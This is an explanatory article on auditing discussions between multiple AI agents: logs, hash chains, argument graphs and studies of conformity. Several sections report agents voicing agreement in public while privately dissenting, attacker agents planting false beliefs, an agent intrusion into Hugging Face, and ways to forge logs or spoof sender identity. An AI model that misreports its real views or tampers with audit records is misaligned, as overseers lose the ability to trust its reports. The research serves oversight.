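A transcript of an ordinary majority vote can't support an inference this exact. The method doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. With three experts running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the default version of ARGORA beat every simpler method that Jin and colleagues tested on four of seven benchmarks, tied for first on one and was slightly behind on two. When the experts disagreed, using the argument scores corrected more errors than it introduced on six of the seven benchmarks.

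The deletion test is exact because the graph's scores are computed with ordinary arithmetic. It doesn't show what agent C would have written if it had never read the remark. The starting scores also come from a language model, and nothing in the graph explains why the objection deserved 0.60 and not 0.30. If it had started at 0.30, approval would have won even without the remark. ARGORA also drops arguments that closely resemble earlier ones, so the graph can't replace the transcript.

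ARGORA may also overrule its own graph. The orchestrator separately judges the main answers without seeing their computed strengths. If it prefers a different winner with enough confidence, the system can delete one link to make the graph agree. The log records this, but the reason for the deletion is an opaque model's judgement.

Sterling's ledger, TRACE and ARGORA can all show how a system got from the agents' contributions to a decision, but not why an agent made a particular contribution. The same node would appear in the graph whether Agent A mentioned the change of bank because the dates matched or because its training favours finding excuses for applicants.

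### What a readable log leaves out

Agent A's reasoning text is the most obvious place to look for its reason, but the bank may not be able to obtain it. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning, partly for competitive reasons, and gave users a model-written summary instead. OpenAI's programming interface can also return reasoning in encrypted form, which a customer can store and send back to the model but can't read. Kuehlewind and Birkholz allow for this by including reasoning in their audit records only "where exposed". A summary is better than nothing, but it is also generated text, and an auditor can't tell what it omits.

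Logs can also mislead by containing more than the agents saw. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so programs that run long discussions often drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. The transcript still contains the full messages, and a reader will assume that the agents had them all. If the program dropped agent C's first message before round 3, a reader could think that agent C reconsidered its objection to the loan, when the objection was just missing from its prompt. The only reliable protection is to store each prompt exactly as the model received it, which takes much more space because the same messages recur in many prompts.

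Agents can also exchange vectors of numbers instead of text, as in the CIPHER system, and agents built on the same model could in principle pass each other parts of their internal state. A log can store these numbers exactly, and every method for detecting changes to a log works on them, but people can't read them. Translating each vector into the nearest word discards the extra information that made the vectors worth sending.

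### Tracing an answer when the log is lost

Logs are sometimes missing or incomplete. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. Investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs, according to Brian Kuan, a developer of logging software interviewed in *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026).

As a fallback, Nian and colleagues proposed in *When Only the Final Text Survives* that each agent's choice of words carry a faint signal. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Their method uses a secret key for each agent to shift these probabilities slightly. No single word identifies the agent, but over a longer passage the choices form a pattern that matches its key. An auditor who holds all the keys slides a window along the text, scores each stretch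 against each key, and looks for points where the best match changes.

In tests with four to six agents, the signal matched 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. Language models working from the text alone matched less than a third. The signal also helped identify which agent had caused a failure when Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from transcripts. Three standard methods found the responsible agent at most 4 per cent of the time without the signal and 21 to 25 per cent with it. With names intact and no signal, the same methods reached 35 to 54 per cent, so the signal restored only part of the lost accuracy.

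The method needs cooperative agents. Heavy rewriting gradually removes the signal, and Nian and colleagues didn't test the method against anyone trying to remove or forge the signal. The method is therefore more suitable when an honest company has lost its records than when a dishonest one has destroyed them.

### Detecting changes to a log

A company could hide a disagreement by editing a single message in the log. If it changed agent C's first message from "reject" to "approve", the loan would appear to have had unanimous support from the start. Hash chaining makes this kind of edit detectable.

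Each entry in a hash chain contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, computes the fingerprint of entry n as

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, contentₙ)

where H is SHA-256, a standard method for computing fingerprints. Real SHA-256 fingerprints are 64 characters long when written in the usual way. The ones below are shortened and invented.

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of previous entry | Own fingerprint |
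|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent C: reject, two missed payments | 0000 | 7b1e |
| 2 | Agent A: the applicant was changing banks | 7b1e | c409 |
| 3 | Agent C: approve | c409 | 52fa |

If someone changes "reject" to "approve" in entry 1, its fingerprint changes, perhaps to e83d. Entry 2 still contains the old fingerprint, 7b1e, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds the break. The forger could update entry 2 to match, but this changes entry 2's own fingerprint and breaks its link with entry 3. To hide the edit, the forger has to recompute every later entry.

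Whoever controls the whole file can recompute the fingerprints in moments, because the method is public. The new chain would be consistent and would end in, say, 9a06 instead of 52fa. Removing entries from the end is even easier. If the company deletes entry 3, the first two entries still match, so nothing needs to be recomputed. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) reports that a chain exposed a change to the first record in a test with four records, but that such a chain can't reveal that entries are missing from the end without outside help.

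An outside witness can provide that help simply by regularly storing the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. A witness who noted "three entries, 52fa" will notice both a rewritten chain and a missing third entry. The witness doesn't need to see any of the bank's data, but it must be independent of the bank. Changes made between checks can still go unnoticed, so frequent checks matter. Kuan's open-source package, halo-record, builds this kind of chain inside an AI agent, and he plans to fund the work by selling a witness service. He therefore has a commercial interest in arguing for a witness, though the argument is sound.

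Digital signatures guard against a different problem, someone adding an entry in another party's name. Each signer has a private key to produce signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. If agent C signs its messages, nobody without its private key can forge one. In practice the bank probably holds all three agents' keys, so signatures would protect the log from outsiders and from one agent posing as another, but not from the bank. Kuehlewind and Birkholz therefore want a recorder that is separate from the agent. They also suggest remote attestation, in which a machine supplies evidence of what software it was running when it produced a record.

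None of this proves that the log contains every event. Suppose agents A and B reach their decision through a shared file that the logging software doesn't monitor. No entry is created, so there is no gap in the numbering and no broken link, and the witness stores the count of an incomplete log. The best available check is to compare records kept by different parties. If the credit bureau's log shows three queries from the bank and the bank's log shows two, something is missing. Kuehlewind and Birkholz build on this idea by having users, agents and outside services each record their own side of an interaction. They acknowledge that the method fails if a service refuses to keep records or if all the operators collude. It also can't reveal a missing message between two agents inside the same bank, since no outside party sees the message.

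Protecting a log from changes can also conflict with privacy, because a loan file contains personal details that the bank may later have to delete. *aiAuthZ* computes its chain from fingerprints of the sensitive content, so the bank can erase the content without breaking the chain. Halo-record never stores the raw values, only fingerprints and a redacted summary. In both cases, an auditor can still confirm that agent C sent a message at a certain point, even without its text.

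### A log that was wrong from the start

A hash chain preserves whatever the system first wrote, including mistakes. In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) investigated how accurate that first version is. They had built Connexin, a clinical research system whose isolated agents can communicate only through a central relay. The relay checks whether each message is allowed and writes it to a ledger. Connexin had passed all its own tests, but those only checked that it worked as intended.

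Alzahrani and Alaskar then simulated an agent under hostile control. The agent stayed isolated and never bypassed the relay. But the relay took the sender's name from the message itself, so the ledger recorded false senders as genuine. An investigator would have blamed the wrong agent, along with its model and instructions. Alzahrani and Alaskar argue that such a log may be worse than no log, because it leads people confidently to the wrong conclusion.

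The improved relay gives each agent its own secret credential and uses it to identify the sender. It also limits what each agent can reach and keeps the ledger outside the agents' control. It blocked all 1,200 hostile attempts and recorded refused messages under the credentials used to send them. The changes took about 80 lines of code. For short messages, the relay added a median of 0.53 milliseconds compared with a direct connection, and less than half of that came from the security improvements. A language model usually takes seconds to write a reply, so this delay is a poor reason to leave identities unchecked.

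The test used scripted messages between two agents on one machine, with no language model involved. It therefore shows what a compromised agent could do to such a system, but not how often real agents would try. Credentials also can't show that an agent is behaving properly. If malicious text in the applicant's file takes control of agent A, the ledger will still correctly attribute the resulting messages to agent A.

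### What laws and standards ask for

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that systems the Act classes as high-risk can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use such systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

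The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as a high-risk use, so the bank's three agents would probably be covered if they assessed people in the EU. The duties don't apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 only one had appeared, and it covers quality management.

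Article 12 largely leaves open what a log must contain. It sets minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It doesn't mention messages between agents, reasoning text or hash chains. A bank could arguably comply by logging only inputs, outputs and errors, even if nobody could reconstruct the agents' discussion from them.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz are more specific, calling for four linked types of record: interactions, actions, delegations of authority and changes in permissions. Interactions include conversations between agents, so the loan discussion would count. They recommend registering important records with an independent append-only log, which could hold just a fingerprint if the content is confidential. Their proposal is an internet draft, a working document for the body that develops the internet's technical standards,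 and has no legal force. The May 2026 version was set to expire on 19 November 2026.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is also voluntary. A companion report on AI agents says that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions during and after its work. It makes whoever runs the system that coordinates several agents responsible for keeping records coherent across them. It also covers reasoning in more detail than the AI Act does, saying that developers should log how an agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

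The last of these is much harder to supply than the others, because the bank's log can show that agent A retrieved the account history but not that the history affected its answer.

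## What analysis of recorded discussions shows

A log can show which evidence agents kept discussing and which they dropped, even if it can't show which evidence influenced them. In the loan discussion, the agents mention the applicant's income and existing debts only in round 1. By round 3, the only reason any of them gives is the missed payments. An auditor can notice this by comparing the rounds, without rerunning the agents or looking inside a model.

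### Which facts survive

DELIBTRACE, a method that Wan and colleagues published in June 2026, makes this comparison systematically:

1. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, breaks the background to a yes-or-no question into atomic facts, short statements that each express one checkable piece of information. It merges overlapping facts and keeps at most 15.
2. GPT-5 marks a fact as critical if omitting it could change how someone interprets the issue or answers the question.
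3. GPT-5 sorts the facts into four partly overlapping sets, to imitate people who each know part of the story. Each agent receives one set and a starting answer, yes or no.
4. The agents each write an opening message that mentions all their facts, and then discuss the question for three rounds.
5. After each round, GPT-5 checks which facts each agent's message still contains.

Wan and colleagues score survival with the Jaccard index, which compares two sets X and Y:

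J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

The score is the number of facts that appear in both sets, X and Y, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For the system as a whole, X contains every fact the agents started with, and Y contains every fact that still appears in at least one message. If the agents start with ten facts and four still appear after round 3, the score is 4/10, or 0.4.

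For a single agent, X contains only that agent's starting facts. One discussion concerned a woman who planned to stop reminding her boyfriend to renew his passport before a holiday they had paid for. One agent started with facts 1, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10, and its round 2 message contained facts 5, 8 and 9. Two facts are in both sets and seven are in at least one, so the score is 2/7, or about 0.29. Fact 8 lowers the score even though the agent presumably learned it from the discussion. An agent that kept all six of its starting facts and learned four more would score only 0.6. The system-wide score doesn't penalise learning, so it is better evidence of loss.

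The test covered 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit that human readers had disagreed on, and 1,044 news articles on controversial subjects. Before the discussion, the agents' messages together contained at least 99.8 per cent of the critical facts. The table gives the share that remained anywhere in the system after three rounds.

| Model used by all agents | Ethics, fully connected | Ethics, chain | News, fully connected | News, chain |
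|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 77.5% | 64.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 70.9% |

Repeated rewriting explains only part of the loss of critical facts. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their messages about the news three times without reading one another's, the share of these facts they kept fell by 19.2 percentage points, compared with 67.8 points in a full discussion.

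However, the design probably makes the loss larger than it would be at the bank. After the opening message, each agent receives the question, its own previous message and the other agents' messages, but not its original facts. If every agent leaves a fact out of one round, that fact is lost. The bank's agents could keep the applicant's file in their prompts. Some of what looks like forgetting may also be brevity, because the agents had to fit each reply into one paragraph and some models write more briefly than others. When Wan and colleagues asked for short descriptions of news articles, GPT-4.1 used 87 words on average and the other two models used 133 and 146.

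The "critical" labels are also debatable. When three people had to choose which of two facts was critical, their choices matched GPT-5's labels 76.7 per cent of the time, while guessing would have matched about half the time. Their agreement with one another scored only 0.541, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the overall decline doesn't depend on these labels, because the agents lost an even larger share of all facts than of the critical ones.

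Instructing agents to be stubborn preserved a wider range of answers but barely changed the number of facts that remained in the discussion. An auditor therefore can't assume that a discussion still contains the facts that matter just because an agent dissents.

The final messages can also mislead. GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining after round 3 would give a seriously wrong impression of the issue in 64.5 per cent of the ethics cases and 58.4 per cent of the news cases. A summary based on the last round would have the same problem, but an auditor with the full transcript could see what the agents dropped, because the opening messages still contain nearly every critical fact.

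### Finding where the agents disagree

An auditor can't tell whose argument was better by comparing facts across rounds. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, a system that looks for the points where the agents' reasoning diverges.

Software cuts each agent's reasoning into steps and represents the meaning of each step as a list of numbers. It then combines the agents' reasoning into a tree, where next steps with similar enough numbers share a branch and the tree forks otherwise. At each fork, a separate model reads the steps that led there and the next few steps on each branch. It picks the branch with the sounder facts, logic and assumptions, then moves on to the next fork until it reaches an answer.

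In one arithmetic problem about pizza, most agents reached the wrong answer. The forks showed that one line of reasoning mixed up quantities from pizzas of different sizes, and that another counted Kate, who should not have been included. Such mistakes are easier to spot when the competing steps are side by side than in several pages of fluent reasoning.

Yang and colleagues tested AgentAuditor with four multi-agent systems on three mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark. On average, it was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The advantage is clearest when the majority is wrong and at least one agent is right. In those cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AgentAuditor found the right answer 65 per cent of the time. A model that judged the agents' complete reasoning did so 7 per cent of the time, despite reading about twice as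 much text. However, AgentAuditor also overturned about 3 per cent of the correct majorities.

These gains came from small models, and they shrink as the models improve. On GSM8K, the gain was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that already got more than 92 per cent right. The method also can't help if every agent makes the same mistake, because the tree then has no fork. Yang and colleagues trained the auditing model on problems with known answers, but a bank doesn't know the right answer when it decides on a loan.

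In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three agents that finished with a two-to-one split. This happened on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the lone agent was right in 25.5 per cent of those cases. They trained a small statistical classifier to decide when to overturn the majority. It uses 22 features of each log, such as how often the agents changed their answers and whether the minority introduced new arguments. The classifier isn't a language model, but eight of its features are assessments by GPT-4o.

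When the classifier overturned a majority, it was right 81.2 per cent of the time. A language model that judged from the same logs did more harm than good. These results suggest that logs contain clues about who is right that are lost in a vote, and that reading the whole log isn't necessarily the best way to find them. The 81.2 per cent may be too high, though, because He and colleagues tuned the classifier's cutoff on each benchmark to maximise the gain. The method would also miss the loan case, because that vote was unanimous.

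### When confidence decides who speaks

In some systems, most of the agents' answers never reach the transcript. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) audited one such design in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*. Before each turn, every agent privately submits an answer and a confidence score, and only the agent with the highest score then writes a message to the group.

The main test used logs from 4,181 competition mathematics problems, each attempted by three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model from OpenAI. On one problem, where the correct answer was 27, the agents submitted 27, 24 and 30, all with a confidence of 78 out of 100. The system broke the tie in favour of the agent that had submitted 27, but that agent's public message gave the answer as 24. The group recovered in the next round, but someone reading only the public messages would not know that the speaker had just submitted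 the correct answer.

Jiang and colleagues measured three things that a single confidence score can blur together:

- Routing is whether the system picks the right speaker. Choosing the most confident agent selected a correct answer in 49.7 per cent of turns, compared with 49.0 per cent for choosing at random. Even a perfect rule would have reached only 54.9 per cent, because often no agent had the right answer.
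- Calibration is whether the scores match reality. The agents' average confidence was 79 per cent, but only 52 per cent of their answers were correct. A statistical correction almost removed this mismatch on problems it had not been fitted to, but it did not make the scores better at telling right answers from wrong ones.
- Commitment is whether the speaker repeats its submitted answer. In 20.4 per cent of cases it gave a different one, and most of these new answers matched nothing in the earlier discussion that the speaker could see.

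The results varied with the model and the task. When Google's Gemma 4 replaced gpt-oss-120b on the mathematics problems, choosing the most confident agent scored 36.2 per cent, compared with 47.4 per cent for choosing at random. Changing the answer before speaking slightly reduced accuracy in the main test but raised it in the other three combinations of model and subject, by up to 12.2 points. So a reader can't treat high confidence or a last-minute change as a reliable sign of quality without testing the particular system.

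For such tests, Jiang and colleagues propose a "trace-audit card", a standard form on which developers describe a system and report its results. Developers list the models, the number of agents, the prompts, the rule for choosing a speaker and what that speaker can see. They also state how software extracts and compares the answers, and how many cases each percentage is based on. If they can't publish their prompts, they have to say so. Jiang and colleagues did not release the logs behind their own figures, so outsiders can't check those figures. The bank's auditor could use such a card to judge how far to trust the system's transcripts in general, but not to find out why the system reached its decision on one loan.

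### Whether discussion beats a vote

A transcript is less useful for explaining a decision if the discussion made little difference to it. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how much difference discussion makes by having five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks. They compared a majority vote on the first answers with several kinds of debate, where the final answer was either chosen by majority or written by a central agent. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9 per cent accuracy and the best form of debate 73.8 per cent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4 and 69.9 per cent.

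Voting's lead over debate is less consistent than it appears from these averages. Much of the gap for Qwen comes from one arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99 per cent and the debate 76 per cent. Without that test, the two are almost level for Qwen, at 73.2 and 73.4 per cent, while the vote stays about two points ahead for Llama. Debate between copies of these small models probably added little or nothing to a vote.

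Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and the probability that it gives a particular answer is

p = weight of that answer / total weight of all answers

Whenever an agent sees another agent give an answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight. Suppose two agents both start with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one, so that p for the right answer is 2/3. If the first agent sees the second give the right answer, its p rises to 3/4, and if it sees the wrong answer, its p falls to 2/4. The second agent is right with probability 2/3, so the first agent's expected p after the exchange is

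(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 2/4) = 2/3

The discussion behaves like a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. Individual agents may move toward the truth or away from it, but on average another round brings them no closer.

This model's weakness is that its agents only count answers. A good argument from agent A about the change of bank counts no more than a bare "approve". So the proof shows why discussion would be pointless if agents ignored one another's reasons, but not that they do ignore them.

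*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The study formed groups from three different small models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The groups estimated the number of discs in a jar, rated 100 papers submitted to an AI conference and forecast 44 outcomes at the 2026 football World Cup. In all three tasks, the answer the models agreed on was more accurate than the average of their first answers. In the jar task, discussion also worked better than showing the models one another's numbers, which suggests that they used more from the discussion than the numbers alone.

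Groups of three copies of one model showed no clear gain in the jar and paper tasks, which fits the results of Choi and colleagues. Diversity therefore seems to matter more than discussion alone, although the comparison isn't exact, because one study counted votes and the other mostly averaged numbers. The best single model beat the mixed group in all three tasks, but that model was Google's for the jar and football tasks and Anthropic's for the papers, so nobody could have known in advance which one to use.

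Even when discussion helped, the transcript contained little explanation. The messages averaged seven words. Each model's prompt also included its own initial reasoning, which the other models never received, so an auditor would need the full trace to read it.

Developers can also combine voting with discussion. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) describes a design that puts the previous round's majority answer at the start of every agent's prompt. This may help small models keep track of who agrees with whom, but it could also encourage them to follow the majority. A transcript of the agents' messages would not show that they had been given the majority answer.

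### Agreement among agents and among people

A unanimous transcript may look convincing because people often find it hard to agree. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested whether agreement is as hard for agents. The study used records of 100 human groups discussing the Wason task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. For each participant, Shao created an agent that started from that person's initial answer. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that generates long reasoning before answering.

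Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1 per cent ended in full agreement. The matching agent groups reached full agreement 85.2 per cent of the time in chat mode and 95.6 per cent in reasoning mode. Across all 100 groups, the human figure ranges from 24 to 57 per cent, depending on how one counts people who stayed silent or never updated their answers. Shao chose the comparison with the 45 groups after seeing the results, which weakens it somewhat, but a separate comparison based on the answers people submitted gave almost the same gaps.

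Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with ordinary words, so that the agents could not rely on the famous answer, 98.7 per cent of the groups in reasoning mode still agreed. Of all groups, 74 per cent agreed on a wrong answer. The pattern may not extend to questions of opinion. In a small test with five groups discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents held on to their starting views more stubbornly than the people did.

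Shao also ran the original puzzle with the agents unable to read one another's messages. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87 to 31 per cent, so most of the agreement depended on the messages. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100 to 91 per cent. A transcript from either mode would show agents trading arguments and then agreeing, even though most groups in reasoning mode would have agreed without reading the arguments.

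## Experiments comparing what agents say with what they answer in private

A transcript can show every agent agreeing even when some would have answered differently in private. Agent C's final "approve" in the loan discussion may be an example.

### The two-channel method

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, and the program has to send it any earlier text it needs. So a researcher can take everything agent C had received by round 3 and send it twice, once with a request for a message to the group and once with a private question. The program adds only the message to the discussion, and as long as it also keeps the private answer out of agent C's later prompts, the question can't affect what follows. Researchers can't do this with a human committee, because its members remember what they were asked.

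Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, in which people voice agreement without changing their own answer, from private acceptance, in which their own answer changes too. Studies of people under pressure from a majority have mostly found compliance.

*Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) describes an early test with GPT-3.5. Groups of five agents, each representing a country, debated international relations and answered privately before and after the debate. Agents that started alone against the other four changed their private answer in 46 per cent of cases, and 88 per cent of those new answers matched the group's. Some agents that kept their private answer had still voiced a different one in the debate. Because each agent answered privately only twice, the test could not show when a change had happened. In more recent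 studies, agents answer privately in every round.

### False answers that stay out of the discussion

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a few agents keep asserting something false. Ten agents running on the same model discuss one factual question for 16 rounds. Each speaks once per round, in random order, and can read the current round so far and the previous five. In some groups, one or three agents are attackers, told to argue for a particular wrong answer without inventing sources. The other agents are each given an ordinary persona, such as a teacher or an engineer, and are not warned about the attackers.

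The 143 questions come from three public sets. Huang and colleagues kept only questions for which a screening model, answering without discussion, almost never gave the chosen wrong answer. They tested six models and asked every ordinary agent the question privately after each round. A separate model labelled the private answers and the stance of each public message.

Without an attacker, 0.6 per cent of ordinary agents finished with the false answer in private. One attacker raised this to 44.8 per cent, and three raised it to 60.5 per cent.

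Huang and colleagues call a turn exposed if an attacker has spoken before it. With three attackers, ordinary agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6 per cent of exposed turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7 per cent, so the discussion made the attack look much less successful than the private answers did. The table breaks down the agents' public statements by private answer.

| Public message | Private answer false | Private answer true |
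|---|---|---|
| Endorses the false claim | 34.3% | 2.3% |
| Rejects the false claim | 7.4% | 61.9% |
| Hedges, ignores the claim or has no bearing on it | 58.3% | 35.8% |

In one discussion, the agents debated where Jan van de Cappelle was born. The right answer is Amsterdam, but the attackers argued for Orchies. An agent called Grace privately answered "Orchies" both before and after the second round. In its public message between those answers, Grace remarked on how many participants had come across Amsterdam and asked about the discrepancy. A reader of the transcript would probably think Grace was still checking the claim.

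Any agents that changed their answers between speaking and the private question at the end of the round explain little of the gap, because 87.7 per cent of the false private answers were already false before the round began. When an agent's private answer was false both before and after the round, its public message still hedged on the claim or ignored it 57.6 per cent of the time.

The labels are a bigger weakness. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, relabelled 200 private answers and agreed with the first on 87.5 per cent of them. Correcting for the disagreements would lower the final share of false answers from 60.5 to 57.8 per cent. However, the second judge didn't check the public messages, which are harder to label. Huang and colleagues accept that the first judge may have missed implicit endorsements there. The true gap could therefore be smaller than 32 points, although the first judge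 would have had to miss more than half of all endorsements to eliminate it.

The rates also varied widely between models. On one question set, HY3 and gpt-oss-120b both answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly beforehand. With three attackers, HY3 agents ended with the false answer on 25 per cent of those questions, and gpt-oss-120b agents on 80 per cent. None of the six models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to other systems.

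### Agreement that pays

Private answers can also reveal an objection that an agent leaves out of its public messages. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues, 2026) looks for such objections in conversations between two agents about a promotion, the endorsement of a bill or the submission of a manuscript. The agents' roles give them reasons to disagree. In some conversations, the prompts add a past or future relationship, such as a debt to a sponsor, that gives the first agent something to lose by disagreeing openly. No prompt tells either agent to agree.

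Each conversation lasts five rounds. At every turn, an agent states its decision and reasons twice, once in a reply that the prompt describes as confidential and once in public. The experiment runs each combination of ten models, three scenarios and five versions of the relationship five times, for a total of 750 conversations.

Without an added relationship, the first agent's two decisions differed in 2.8 per cent of turns. When agreement was socially useful, they differed in 39.9 per cent. The average conceals very large differences between models:

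| Model | No added relationship | Past relationship | Future relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0.0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GLM-5 | 5.4% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.0% | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
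| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.4% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

When the relationship concerned the future, the first GPT-5.4 agent publicly sided with the other agent in every turn but did so off the record in only a third of them. A transcript of the public discussion would show complete agreement. In one promotion case, an agent wrote off the record that it had backed the committee in public partly out of regard for its sponsor's influence, and that the evidence for promotion was still insufficient.

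*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports even more compliance, but its design favours that result. The prompts give 16 of 20 agents a private objection to a policy and the aim of fitting in. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 per cent of these agents conformed in public, where conforming meant either supporting the policy or making neutral remarks. When YS removed from the prompts both the aim of fitting in and the statement that others seemed supportive, 52 to 92 per cent still conformed, so these instructions explain only part of the conformity.

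### What happens to the group's accuracy

If public messages differ from private answers, the group may decide worse than its members would alone. Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Consensus* with 480 invented workplace decisions. Four agents first decided in isolation whether to proceed with a case, block it or send it for review. They then read comments, supposedly from the other agents, that hinted at a wrong decision without recommending it. Finally, each agent made a public decision and estimated what the others privately thought.

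In one case, a bank's client wants to move $5 million through several newly created anonymous wallets and gives a vague explanation. The right decision is to send the transfer for review. One comment points out that the client has supplied all the required documents.

All nine models did worse after reading such comments. Accuracy fell by 12.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 47.8 points for the small Qwen-2.5-7B, from 77.0 to 29.2 per cent. Depending on the model, between 10 and 47 per cent of cases went from having at least three correct agents to having at most one.

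These figures don't establish that agents concealed their disagreement. The agents gave their private answers before the comments, which may have persuaded them, and nobody asked them privately again. The agents' estimates of one another's private decisions were wrong 56 to 77 per cent of the time, but the researchers had scripted the comments, so each agent had to infer what the others thought from remarks the others hadn't made.

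Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, avoided the first problem by asking agents in every round for a public and a private answer from the same input. In their main task, five agents choose between two job candidates. A shared briefing favours the weaker candidate, but each agent has private notes, and the notes and briefing together favour the stronger one. The group therefore has to share enough notes to find the right answer. In each of three rounds, an agent publicly recommends a candidate and may share one note.

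Mansuri and colleagues say that an agent withholds dissent when its last private answer differs from the visible majority but its next public answer matches it. Their mathematical model describes what happens to a small minority with the right answer in a group that is otherwise wrong. From one round to the next, the minority's size is multiplied by

Λ = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

Here c is the share of opportunities to dissent that agents withhold. Of the agents that withhold, a is the share whose private answer also moves to the majority. The last term, γ, is the rate at which visible disagreement moves agents from wrong to right, minus the rate at which it moves them from right to wrong. The minority grows if Λ is above 1, which happens when c is below a critical value:

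c* = γ / (γ + a)

If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the critical value is about 0.55. With 40 per cent of dissent withheld, Λ is 1 − 0.20 + 0.36 = 1.16, so the correct minority grows by 16 per cent per round. With 70 per cent withheld, Λ is 1 − 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.83, and the minority shrinks.

Tests with nine models mostly fitted this prediction. The further a group's withholding rate rose above its critical value, the less it gained from discussion compared with a vote on its first answers. This held on three of four sets of tasks and was unclear on the fourth. However, the theoretical model underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority, because it ignores the possibility that an agent shares a decisive note.

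"Withholding" is also a misleading name for some of what Mansuri and colleagues counted, because the count includes rounds in which an agent's private answer moved to the majority along with its public one. This was usual for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering, and the notes shared by then usually supported the majority. Many of these agents may have followed the evidence available to them, even if it pointed to the wrong candidate.

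### Showing agents one another's private answers

One possible remedy is to let the agents read what the others answered in private. When Sheshanarayana and colleagues did this, most models returned to roughly the accuracy they had alone. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, went from 29.2 back to 77.1 per cent. But most of the private answers were right, so an agent could have improved just by copying them. Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 72.8 per cent alone, got slightly worse, falling from 59.8 to 56.1 per cent. Neutral comments had hurt it about as much as slanted ones, so any extra text from supposed colleagues may distract this model.

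Mansuri and colleagues tested the remedy more directly by overwriting the agents' public answers. Replacing every public answer with the visible majority answer removed almost all the gain from discussion. Replacing them with the agents' private answers increased the gain for GPT-4o-mini but not for the other three models, whose public and private answers already matched.

In YS's test, an agent either announced that an anonymous poll had found 80 per cent of the group opposed to the policy or voiced only its own concerns. With Llama 3.3 70B, public opposition grew sharply in 36 per cent of scenarios after the poll announcement and in 9 per cent after the agent voiced its own concerns. With GPT-4o, the shares were 25 and 48 per cent, and Kimi-K2.7 didn't react to either message. Publishing private answers therefore seems worth trying when they differ from the public ones, but it can't be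 relied on to improve a decision.

### Why the mismatch runs in opposite directions

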